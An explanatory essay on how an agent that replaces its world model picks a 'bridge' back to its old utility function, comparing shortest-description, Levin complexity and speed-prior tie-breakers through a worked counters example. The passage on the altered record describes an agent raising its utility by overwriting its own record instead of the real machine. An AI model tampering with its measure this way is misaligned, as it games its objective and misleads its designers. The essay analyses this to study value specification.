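# Speed Priors and Computational Cost in Choosing Bridges Between World Models

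## World models, bridges and why a tie-breaker is needed

An agent that plans ahead needs a world model, which describes the states the world can be in and how the agent's actions change them. Much of the literature calls this an ontology. The agent also needs a utility function, which assigns every state a number, with higher numbers for better states. If the agent later replaces its world model with a more accurate one, its utility function is still defined on the old model's states. The agent can't use it to choose actions again until it has a bridge, which is a map from the new states to the old ones. Usually many bridges fit everything anyone has checked, and the usual tie-breaker is to take the one with the shortest description. But a bridge with a short description can take astronomically long to evaluate. This raises the questions of whether the choice should also take computing time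 into account, and whether the chosen bridge would then be closer to what the designers wanted the agent to value.

Suppose a cleaning robot models a flat as four rooms, each clean or dirty. This model has sixteen states, and the robot's utility function counts the clean rooms. A new version of the software models the flat as a grid of one-centimetre cells, each with some amount of dust. The new model is much better at predicting where dust will settle, but it has no rooms and nothing in it is clean or dirty, so the robot can't look up the utility of any of its new states. To use the old utility function, the robot needs a bridge, which is a full set of answers to questions such as which cells make up the kitchen, how much dust makes a room dirty, and whether the inside of a cupboard counts.

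De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treated the problem formally. His example is an agent that was taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and a quantum model may contain no reference to atoms. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives the human parallel of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on it. In Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the designer specifies the objects that matter before the agent has learned its model, so the learned model may contain nothing that fits the specification. A tie-breaker is needed for the opposite problem, when there are too many matches.

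### Does the agent have to switch at all?

One could object that a well-built agent never faces a crisis or needs a bridge. Its designers could write its utility function in the same ontology as its prior, the probability distribution over candidate hypotheses that is fixed before any evidence comes in. Observations can then only shift probability among hypotheses that were in the prior from the start, and the utility function applies to every one of them.

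Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an undated article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, works through an example of such an agent. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. Arbital's variant, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes of classical atoms, and its utility function measures the amount of diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, no simple universe of classical atoms can explain them by itself. The simplest remaining hypothesis is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what reaches the agent's webcam. The utility function still works under this hypothesis, but it counts only diamond in the outer universe that contains the computer. Ordinary diamonds,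 being simulated, count for nothing, and we can't predict what the agent would do.

The objection is right that this agent never switches, but the agent has still lost what its designers meant by "diamond". Most agents that people would actually build are also different from this one, because they learn their world models in whatever internal format the learning process finds. Arbital notes that there is no general rule for finding the diamonds inside an arbitrary program that happens to predict a webcam well. A bounded agent will also change its representation to be more efficient, probably long before it discovers any new physics.

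People seem to manage such changes fairly well. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) offers an explanation: human values aren't defined at the lowest level of description, so they can survive even a radical change in what people know about that level. This explanation applies to discoveries about quarks, but less well to a change in the high-level model itself. It also assumes some working link between the levels, which is itself a bridge.

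The problem also arises for agents that never have a crisis while running. De Blanc imagines programmers who write a utility function for one comprehensible ontology and have it translated to a family of others before turning the agent on. He also mentions an agent that has a single model but utilities for only some of its states, and so has to generalise to the rest.

An agent needs no bridges if its utility is defined over its inputs alone, as in AIXI, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the environment, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) avoids bridges more subtly, using rewards that depend on what the agent could observe by experiment and therefore make sense in every ontology. But a designer who starts with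 a reward written for one ontology still has to extend it to the others, and Kosoy leaves the choice of method open.

### De Blanc's construction

De Blanc uses models with a finite set of hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probability of each new state given the previous one. A single matrix A holds the probability of each sensor reading given the new state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.

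The bridge φ maps new states to old ones because the utility function U takes only old states as input. The translated utility function is U∘φ, which applies φ first and then U. De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so it maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility is then the average of the old utilities under that distribution.

De Blanc wants the choice of φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are isomorphic (identical except for labels), φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. He therefore adds a reverse map from old states to new, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it needn't be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other through the two maps. If we translate a state of the new model to the old model with φ, let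 the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should also agree.

"Close" needs a number, and de Blanc uses Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q over the same outcomes, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log₂ (P(i)/Q(i)).

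It is zero when the two distributions are the same and infinite when Q gives no probability to something that P allows. If P is certain of an outcome to which Q gives probability one half, the divergence is one bit; at one quarter it is two bits. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

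(His printed formula has an extra φ⁻¹ or φ in the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes clash. His description in words gives the terms above.)

In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (2011), one reader asked why de Blanc chose this divergence, given that it isn't symmetric. The asymmetry does little harm, since he always treats a model's own matrix as the true distribution and adds up both directions. Another reader made the stronger objection that looking for a specific algorithm was premature when the choice of ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems.

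### The corridor

De Blanc tried the criterion on one small case. An agent models its world as a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it in place. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

A hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements, found several local optima. The best result from ten runs was this φ:

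| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map φ sends the end squares to the old end squares and splits the middle square almost evenly between the two old squares that had no end wall. Under U∘φ, the right-hand square has utility 1 and every other square has utility 0, which matches the answer most people would give intuitively.

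The even split is a compromise. If φ sent the middle square entirely to old square 3, a step right would reach the old right end, which de Blanc's reverse map sends to the new right end. In the five-square model the same step stops one square short, so the true outcome would get a probability of about zero and the divergence would be enormous. Sending the middle square entirely to old square 2 causes the same problem for a step left. The even split avoids both problems but is still inaccurate. For a step left from the middle, the simulation gives the correct square a probability of only about 0.355, which is a divergence of 1.5 bits.

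De Blanc considers one other answer, though he calls it a stretch. Perhaps the agent should stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor turned out longer than expected. His criterion excludes the bridge that would produce this answer. That bridge would map new square 4 to the old right end, where the old model predicts that the agent sees the end wall, but the agent doesn't see it from new square 4.

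He also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This overstates the result for the middle square, since the round trip returns there with probability 0.276 and otherwise mostly lands on one of its two neighbours. A goal at either end doesn't have this problem. But if the agent had valued old square 2, the middle square would now be worth 0.503, which reflects the compromise more than anything a designer intended.

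The criterion measures only how well the models simulate each other, not how long φ takes to write down or evaluate. This doesn't matter when φ is a table of twenty numbers, but de Blanc says the method isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. A model with a hundred yes-or-no facts, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and φ needs a column for each. For models of that size, a bridge has to be a program that computes the old state on demand, so its length and speed both matter.

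### Why many bridges fit

Size also makes it impossible to check a bridge on every state. A check running at a billion states a second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in three thousand of those 2¹⁰⁰ states. The tested states are those on which someone has checked the candidate bridges and the candidates agree. On untested states, the candidates can differ. If the old model has k states and the new one has m untested states, each untested state could map to any of the k old ones, so any non-random bridge that passes the tests belongs to a family of kᵐ bridges that all pass. With four old states and ten untested new ones, that is 1,048,576 bridges.

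Most of those are too contrived for anyone to propose, but some rivals are sensible. Arbital discusses what a diamond maximizer should do about carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. Suppose that every tested state contains only carbon-12. One bridge maps any nucleus with six protons to the old model's "carbon atom", and another also requires six neutrons. The two agree on every tested state, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether the agent values diamonds made of carbon-14, and more tests on carbon-12 can't settle the question. The shortest-description rule would probably favour the first bridge, because it has one condition fewer. Perhaps that's what the designers wanted, but the rule doesn't take their wishes into account. Arbital considers a choice like this a question of value, which could depend on arbitrarily complicated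 considerations.

Some ties remain even when the check covers every state. Suppose the old and new models both include a coin in a sealed box, and whether it shows heads or tails affects nothing the agent can do or see. Swapping heads with tails in both directions of any bridge leaves de Blanc's score unchanged, because he wanted labels to make no difference. But if the utility function gives 1 to heads and 0 to tails, the swap reverses what the agent values. Kosoy would rule out such a utility function from the start, because the agent could never learn from any experiment how well it was doing.

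*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from Quine's point that models can make identical predictions and still have quite different insides, and then finds conditions under which translation must succeed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree about the probabilities of two observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable accounts for the whole connection between the two observables, so the observables are independent once its value is known. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when it can also be determined from either observable alone. The paper's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any one chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and distant chunks are independent given the temperature. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either observable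 as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each.

Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which could hardly happen if they had to consider every rival reading. This is a fair reason not to take the figure of a million bridges at face value. It suggests that people have a good tie-breaker, but it doesn't show what the tie-breaker is. The theorem also constrains the translation only on states with nonzero probability under the shared distribution. For a situation that is impossible under both models, or so unlikely that nobody has sampled it, the translation can take any value.

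### Programs, description length and running time

To compare bridges by simplicity, one needs a common way of writing them down. A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. A universal machine is one that can imitate any other computing machine when it has a description of that machine to work from; an ordinary computer, with enough memory, is an example. Fix a universal machine M. The description length of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes M output x:

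K(x) = min { length(p) : M(p) = x }.

The program for a bridge has to take any state of the new model as input and return the old state, or the probabilities of the old states. A program's running time on a given input, which does not affect K, is the number of steps M takes before it halts.

K depends on the machine. If N is another universal machine, M can run any program for N with an interpreter for N placed in front of it. The description length of x on M is therefore at most its description length on N plus the length of the interpreter. The interpreter's length is the same for every x, but it needn't be small compared with the difference in description length between two bridges. If the interpreters in both directions take 500 bits each, changing the machine could reverse any lead of less than 1,000 bits.

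Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain when the choice of machine matters. If an agent only predicts a sequence, a poor choice causes a limited number of extra mistakes, because the data keep correcting it. They show that a poor choice can do lasting damage to AIXI, which chooses its own actions. In one of their examples, the prior gives high probability to a world where any departure from some fixed policy earns zero reward forever, so the agent never departs from the policy and never finds out that the penalty doesn't exist. A bridge on untested states looks more like the AIXI case, since by definition there are no data from those states to correct it.

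Description length can serve as a tie-breaker if it sets the prior. Each bridge φ gets a weight of 2^(−K(φ)), as Leike and Hutter describe for environments, so every additional bit halves the weight. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two bridges after testing equal their prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the test results. The two bridges agree on the tested states, so that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A bridge ten bits shorter than another is therefore favoured 1,024 to 1, however many tests both have passed. Kosoy suggests extending a reward function beyond its original ontology either by taking the extension with the shortest description or by averaging over all extensions in proportion to a simplicity prior.

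Neither accounts for running time. A 300-bit program that halts in a microsecond and a 300-bit program that halts after 2³⁰⁰ steps get the same weight, although an agent could only use the first to evaluate a state. Levin complexity and speed priors penalize running time as well as program length.

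## A worked case of short slow bridges and long fast ones

A made-up example shows that a shorter bridge can take much longer to run than a longer one. An agent's old model of a machine has two counters, each holding a prime number below 2⁸⁰. The utility of a state is the value of the smaller counter. The new model predicts the machine better but has no counters. Its main state is one 160-bit number, the product of the two primes. Its working memory also holds a scrambled record of the counters' bits. The scrambling is a fixed shuffle with no secret key, so a short program can undo it.

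A bridge takes the product and the record and returns two primes, and the agent then applies its old utility function to the result, as in de Blanc's construction. There are four candidates:

- A uses trial division. It divides the product by 2, 3, 4 and so on until it has found two prime factors.
- B ignores the product and unscrambles the record.
- C looks up the product in a table of past cases. If the product isn't there, C returns the first entry.
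- D is a sophisticated factoring program that returns the same two primes as A for every product.

| Bridge | Length | Steps per state | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trial division | 200 bits | 2⁸⁰ | 38 million years |
| B, unscrambling | 250 bits | 2²⁰ | 1 millisecond |
| C, table | 10⁹ bits | 2¹⁰ | 1 microsecond |
| D, factoring program | 5,000 bits | 2⁴⁰ | 18 minutes |

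These figures are stipulated but plausible. If each division counts as one step, trial division can take about 2⁸⁰ steps. A table of 10⁹ bits can hold about four million entries, each with a product and its smaller prime, and a binary search through them takes 22 comparisons. D is slower than it needs to be. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports the factoring of an 896-bit product of two primes, so a 160-bit product is easy for real factoring programs.

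Suppose the table comes from a period when both models ran side by side and someone logged the true counters. Those four million cases are the tested states, and all four candidates agree on them. We can check A without running it for 38 million years, because a product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors for it to find.

The description-length prior favors A if no shorter programs exist. A is 50 bits shorter than B, so its odds against B are about 10¹⁵ to 1. A different universal machine could easily reverse that, so the example assumes one fixed machine throughout.

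If only time counts, C is the best choice, since it is about a thousand times as fast as B. That choice also depends on the machine. C takes 2¹⁰ steps only if the table is already in memory and the machine can jump to any part of it. *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017) uses a machine that reads its program from a one-way tape, so no program can finish in fewer steps than it has bits. On that machine C would need at least 10⁹ steps, or about 2³⁰, and B would be the fastest.

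B comes second on both length and time, so neither rule picks it, but a measure that combines the two could.

### Two programs for one map

A and D are different programs for the same map. They return the same primes in every state, so they give every state the same utility, and an agent that could wait long enough would make the same choices with either. A, B and C are different maps that happen to agree on the tested states.

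Length and running time are properties of programs, and a map is scored by whichever of its programs does best on the measure in use. A and D compute the same map. Its description length is 200 bits, the length of A, and D computes it in 2⁴⁰ steps, but neither program is both that short and that fast. D's length of 5,000 bits doesn't affect the map's description length, because A is shorter.

The best known running time for a map can change a lot while the map stays the same, as it has for factoring. Trial division takes about N^(1/2) steps to factor N. For methods that make no random choices, the best proven bound had fallen to about N^(1/5). Rousseau (2026) then proved, in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*, that the exponent can be as small as one likes for large enough N. Rousseau's program finds the smallest prime factor of any number, so running it, dividing by that factor, and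 running it again gives A's map exactly. The bound contains constants of unknown size, so it doesn't show that the program would be quick on 160-bit numbers.

An agent that uses description length to choose a map therefore doesn't have to run the shortest program for it. It can choose the map because A is short and then run D, which cuts the wait from 38 million years to 18 minutes. But it needs a proof that D computes the same map, because there are too many possible inputs (2¹⁶⁰) to test.

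Hutter (2001), in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, describes a program that starts from a short specification of a function, searches for proofs that faster programs compute the same function, and uses the fastest one it has found. Apart from constants, it is both the shortest and the fastest of the programs whose equivalence and speed can be proved. So in theory a short program needn't be slow on very large inputs, but the constants include the proof search, which could take far more than 2⁸⁰ steps.

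### Where the maps differ

Smaller numbers make the differences between the maps easier to see. Suppose the counters hold 11 and 17, whose product is 187, and the first entry in C's table is the pair 2 and 3. The last three columns give the utility of each state under each map.

| State | Product | Record | A and D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past case | 187 | 11, 17 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Altered record | 187 | 13, 17 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
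| Three primes | 1,309 | 11, 17 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Not in the table | 247 | 13, 19 | 13 | 13 | 2 |

In the second row, something has changed the record but not the machine. Most people would say that B is wrong here, because the designers cared about the counters and not about the record of what they held. The error also creates a bad incentive, because with the full-sized numbers an agent using B could raise its utility to almost 2⁸⁰ by overwriting its own record, without touching the machine. De Blanc's objection to reward signals applies here too.

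The third row has a product of three primes. Perhaps the machine has a third counter, holding 7, that the old model left out. A returns the two smallest primes it finds, so the utility now depends on a counter the designers didn't know about. B still reports the two counters they had in mind. They might have wanted to include the third counter if they had known about it, but the old utility function doesn't determine whether they would have.

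The fourth row covers an ordinary product that never came up while both models were running. A and B handle it correctly, but C does not. This would be by far the most common failure, since there are more than 10⁴⁴ pairs of primes below 2⁸⁰ and the table covers only four million of them. An agent using C might also try to keep the machine in states the agent has seen before, because every unfamiliar product gets the low utility of the first entry.

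A tie-breaker affects the agent's values only in states like these. In all other states the maps agree, and the choice affects only how long the agent waits for an answer. The choice can change the agent's decisions only if its actions can make the untested states more or less likely. For example, if nothing the agent does could alter the record, B's mistake about altered records would never change a decision.

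Description length picks the map that handles an altered record correctly, but only because trial division is 50 bits shorter than unscrambling. That difference has nothing to do with whether records are trustworthy. If unscrambling had taken only 150 bits, the same rule would have picked B.

### How fast programs come to be long

The simplest way to make a program fast is to store the answers. For any string x, there is a program that prints x and is about as long as x. C stores the outputs of a map in the same way. It takes 10⁹ bits to cover four million products and would take more than 10⁴⁶ bits to cover every pair of primes.

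Stored answers needn't contain new information. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, quote an example from the physicist Charles Bennett. An ephemeris lists the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a hundred years. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating. C's table has the same kind of redundancy. Each entry contains a 160-bit product and an 80-bit prime that A could recompute from the product, so a third of the table is there only to save time.

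Special cases also make a program longer, because each adds code that helps with only some inputs. A program like D might use one method when the product has a small factor, another when its two factors are close together, and a third for everything else, plus rules for deciding which to try. C is the extreme case, with a separate rule for every input it can handle.

A longer program isn't necessarily faster, since it may just perform pointless steps, as Antunes and colleagues point out. A program can also be much faster without being much longer. B is only 50 bits longer than A and 2⁶⁰ times as fast, because the new model already keeps a record, but B depends on that record staying accurate.

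Vereshchagin and Shen describe the trade-off by setting a time limit and asking for the shortest program that finishes within it. With a low limit, the shortest program for most strings is one that prints them directly. As the limit rises, the required length stays the same or falls until it reaches the description length. Of the four bridges, the shortest that finishes in time is C for limits from 2¹⁰ steps up to 2²⁰, B from there up to 2⁸⁰, and A beyond that, and it is never D.

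Raising the limit for bridges can change the map and therefore what the agent values, whereas for a single string it only changes which program prints the string. Suppose the agent allows half a millisecond per state. At a billion steps a second that is 500,000 steps, which is too few for B, so the agent uses C. If a hardware upgrade makes the computer three times as fast, B fits within the limit, so the agent switches to B and its values change in every state where B and C disagree.

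### How short programs come to be slow

A loop takes about the same number of bits to write however many times it repeats. Raising a program's stopping point from 2²⁰ to 2⁸⁰ changes only the exponent, so it adds a couple of bits at most but makes the program run 2⁶⁰ times as long.

Exhaustive search loops over possible answers. A can test whether a number is a factor but has no information about where to look for one. Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, gives a more extreme example, a tiny program that lists every string of bits in order of length. It will eventually print any finite string, but it prints more than a trillion others before it reaches a row of forty 1s. A program written to print only that row needs about forty steps. Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) describes another very short program, which runs all possible programs at once. The first program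 gets every second step, the next gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so the hundredth gets one step in 2¹⁰⁰. Either of these short programs would also need a test that picks out the right answer before it could serve as a bridge.

A bridge can also be short because it reruns a model from the beginning. If the cleaning robot's new model keeps a log of everything the robot has done, a bridge could replay the whole log through the old four-room model to decide whether the kitchen is dirty now. It would need no rules about how much dust makes a room dirty. But each answer would take longer as the log grew, and because the bridge wouldn't use any information about the dust itself, it would repeat all of the old model's mistakes.

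The new model can be rerun in the same way. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) discuss a predictor, a learned model whose internal state people want to translate, and a reporter, a bridge trained to answer human questions from that state. They consider penalizing a reporter for using results from late in the predictor's computation. They note that if the reporter's own computing time carried no penalty, this would favor a reporter that reads only the earliest inputs and recomputes the rest.

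No computable function of a string's length limits how long the string's shortest program can take to run. Antunes and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose one could compute a time limit within which the shortest program for any string of n bits must finish. One could then run every program up to slightly more than n bits long for that long, and pick the shortest one that printed the string. Its length would be the string's description length, which no program can compute for every string.

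Vereshchagin and Shen recount that in 1965, in his first paper on description length, Kolmogorov called it an important drawback that his measure ignored the effort of running the program. He expected mathematicians to prove that some objects have short programs, all of which take unrealistically long to run, and later results showed this. He planned a paper on how program length depends on the time allowed, but never published it.

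Schmidhuber objects to priors based on the shortest programs because they give high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He argues that this doesn't match our intuitive idea of simplicity. In *The New AI* he assumes that a machine generates the data we observe, and finds it plausible that this machine has limited computing resources. If so, data that take immense time to compute should be improbable.

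The argument doesn't carry over directly to bridges. A bridge is an interpretation of what the designers meant, and a limit on the machine that generates the world is no reason to think a slow interpretation is less likely to be right. The agent still has a practical reason to count time, because it has to run the bridge on every state it considers. But that reason applies first to the choice of program, and only then to the choice of map. It rules out running A, but the agent can run D instead without changing its values.

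## Levin complexity and the speed prior

Levin complexity combines a program's length and its running time in one score. For a string x it is

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : M(p) = x },

where time(p) is the number of steps the universal machine M takes to print x from the program p. Doubling the running time adds one to the score, just as one more bit of program does. This separates the two 300-bit programs that description length couldn't tell apart. At a billion steps a second, a microsecond is about 2¹⁰ steps, so the fast program scores 310, while the one that takes 2³⁰⁰ steps scores 600.

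The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined Kt in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), the online version of a 1984 paper. He showed that an algorithm can list all strings with Kt equal to n in time exponential in n. Up to a constant, Kt is the smallest measure with this property.

Kt and the speed priors that grew out of it apply to strings, and none of the works that define them mentions bridges. A bridge takes a state as input, so using these measures to score one extends their definitions and requires deciding which running time to count. Levin also defined a version, Kt(x/y), for producing x from an input y, and an agent could use it to pick a bridge separately for each state.

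That would work badly in the example of the two counters. Bridge A factors the product by trial division, dividing by every number up to the larger prime. When the counters hold 11 and 17, this takes only sixteen divisions, so A scores 200 + 4 = 204. Bridge B, which unscrambles the record, scores 250 + 20 = 270 in every state. A would therefore be chosen wherever both primes are below 2⁷⁰, which is about one pair in 800,000, and B would be chosen elsewhere. The agent's utility would depend on the product in some states and on the record in others, which the designers did not intend.

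It makes more sense to score each bridge using its running time on its slowest state, which is about 2⁸⁰ steps for A. Scoring a single string of a bridge's answers for all N states would give almost the same ranking, because going through N states adds about log₂ N to every bridge's score.

### Universal search

The rule that one bit of program length counts as much as one doubling of running time comes from Levin's universal search, a method for solving problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. The search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits about 2^(−ℓ) of the total time. By the Kraft inequality, these shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

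An ℓ-bit program that needs t steps then finishes after the whole search has taken about 2^ℓ × t steps. The program's score, ℓ + log₂ t, is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so it measures how long the search takes to finish the program. Doubling the program's running time doubles the search time, as does adding one bit, which halves the program's share of the steps.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state that the search is guaranteed to take at most 2^ℓ times as long as the best program for the task, where ℓ is that program's length. This factor is the same for every instance of the task, but it can be enormous, and for B it would be 2²⁵⁰.

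A candidate bridge would pass the check if it gave the right answer on the four million tested states. Running the check multiplies every candidate's time by about 2²², so it adds 22 to each score and doesn't change the order. The search would reach B after about 2²⁹² steps and A about a thousand times later. Nobody could run a search that long, so Kt is useful here only for ranking bridges that someone has already found. Achille and Soatto also restrict their theory to tasks where a checker can verify any answer, and nobody can check a bridge's answers on the untested states.

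### When a longer bridge wins

Suppose one bridge takes t₁ steps, and a rival is Δ bits longer but takes only t₂ steps. The longer bridge has the lower score when Δ + log₂ t₂ < log₂ t₁, or

Δ < log₂(t₁/t₂).

B is 50 bits longer than A and 2⁶⁰ times as fast, so it beats A by 10 bits. C, the table of past cases, is about 10⁹ bits longer than B and only 2¹⁰ times as fast, so it loses to B by about a billion bits. D, the sophisticated factoring program, is 4,800 bits longer than A and 2⁴⁰ times as fast, so it loses to A by 4,760 bits.

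| Bridge | Length | log₂ of steps | Length + log₂ steps | 2 × length + log₂ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, unscrambling | 250 | 20 | 270 | 520 |
| A, trial division | 200 | 80 | 280 | 480 |
| D, factoring program | 5,000 | 40 | 5,040 | 10,040 |
| C, table | about 10⁹ | 10 | about 10⁹ | about 2 × 10⁹ |

(The last column is the score under Schmidhuber's speed prior.)

Kt therefore changes the winner from A to B. In this example B is probably the worse choice, because it gives the wrong answer whenever something alters the record.

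The logarithm also makes the penalty for time very small. A takes 38 million years per state and D takes 18 minutes, yet Kt ranks A far ahead. Going from n² to n³ steps can make a program unusable, but when n is 2²⁰ it adds only 20 bits, the equivalent of two and a half characters of ordinary text. So a slow bridge loses under Kt only if some fast bridge is almost as short.

The map that A and D share scores 280 bits, but 80 of those bits are a penalty for steps the agent would never take, since it would run D instead. Without that penalty, the map would score better than B's.

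A better algorithm could also reverse the result. Any program for A's map that was shorter than 230 bits and ran in 2⁴⁰ steps would score below 270. Such a program is plausible because Pollard's rho method, which fits in a few lines of code, usually finds an 80-bit prime factor in around 2⁴⁰ steps. Kt is defined as the minimum over all programs, including undiscovered ones, but an agent can only compare the ones it knows. Learning a faster program for a map can therefore change what the agent values under Kt, whereas under description length it changes only how long the agent waits.

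### FAST and the two speed priors

Kt ranks candidates, and a prior also gives them weights. Schmidhuber introduced his speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, as a prior over whole universes. Two years later, *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) called it a new simplicity measure. He built it on the FAST algorithm, a version of universal search that runs every program and prints the output without checking it.

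FAST works in phases. In phase i it runs every program of at most i bits, from the beginning, for 2^(i − length) steps:

- In phase 1, the two one-bit programs get one step each.
- In phase 2, the one-bit programs get two steps each and the four two-bit programs get one.
- In phase 3, the one-bit programs get four steps each, the two-bit programs two, and the eight three-bit programs one, for a total of 24 steps.

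Phase i takes i × 2ⁱ steps in all. Restarting in each phase wastes little, because every phase is more than twice as long as the one before. A program first finishes in the phase whose number equals its length plus the logarithm of its running time, rounded up. B would finish in phase 270 and A in phase 280.

FAST gives long programs a much larger share of the steps than Schmidhuber's simpler scheme for running all programs at once, which gives the hundredth program one step in 2¹⁰⁰. When programs are ordered by length, the hundredth has six bits, so FAST gives it one step in 640 in phase 10.

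Schmidhuber's postulate is that everything FAST can't compute within time t should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the last, so he gives phase i a probability of 2^(−i). Within a phase, each program that prints x adds 2^(−length):

S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) Σₚ 2^(−length(p)),

where the inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i.

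Schmidhuber also gives a way to sample from this prior with a coin. The sampler tosses the coin until it lands heads and, if that takes i tosses, sets a limit of 2ⁱ steps. It then runs the machine, and whenever the machine reads another program bit, the sampler tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the limit. The average running time is infinite, because each possible starting limit is twice the previous one but half as likely, so each adds the same amount to the average.

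Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrote the prior in a form that is easier to compare with Kt. Up to a constant factor,

S_Fast(x) = Σₚ 2^(−2 × length(p)) / time(p),

with the sum over all programs that print x. A program's length counts twice here. The coin is less likely to produce a longer program in the first place, and a longer program also gets less time in each phase, so it first finishes in a later and less probable phase. Filan and colleagues proposed a second speed prior in which length counts once:

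S_Kt(x) = Σₚ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p).

Kt is program length plus the logarithm of running time. It matches S_Kt rather than Schmidhuber's speed prior, although encyclopedia summaries often describe the speed prior this way.

S_Kt favors B over A by 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1, but S_Fast favors A by 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) to 1. Under S_Fast, B's extra 50 bits reduce its weight relative to A by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, while its speed increases it by a factor of only 2⁶⁰. A longer bridge gets more weight under S_Fast only if Δ is less than half of log₂(t₁/t₂).

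Both rules use a score of the form length + c × log₂ time, with c = ½ for S_Fast and c = 1 for Kt. Setting c = 0 gives description length. A and B tie at c = 5/6. The search argument justifies c = 1 when the aim is to find a program quickly, but it gives no reason for the meaning of a utility function to depend on the same value of c.

The disagreement also depends on the size of the counters. If they held primes of up to b bits, A would take about 2ᵇ steps, while B would hardly slow down. S_Kt then favors B when b is more than about 70, and S_Fast favors B when b is more than about 120, so the two priors disagree only between those sizes.

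### Theorems about strings

Schmidhuber's postulate also holds for S_Kt. Filan and colleagues proved that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. To avoid double counting, they include such a string only if all its shorter prefixes can be printed within t steps. Every program that contributes to the total takes more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^(−length)/t, and by the Kraft inequality the values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1.

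Under the speed prior, a very slow bridge can still end up with most of the weight. All the programs that take 2⁸⁰ steps or more have a combined prior weight of at most 2⁻⁸⁰, but the bridges that pass the tests also start with tiny weights, the largest being about 2⁻²⁷⁰ in the example. After the tests, only their relative weights matter. If the new model had kept no record, B wouldn't exist, and A would hold nearly all the remaining weight despite its running time of 38 million years.

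Their main theorem is about prediction. A predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time, guesses each bit before seeing it, and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 for each guess. Let L be the expected total loss, over n bits, of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If a polynomial-time calculation can give those probabilities to within a constant factor, then a predictor using S_Kt loses at most

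2D + 2√(L × D)

more than that, where D = O(log n), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times log n. If the sequence involves no randomness, L is zero and the predictor makes only about log n mistakes. In the worst case the extra loss is of the order of √(n log n).

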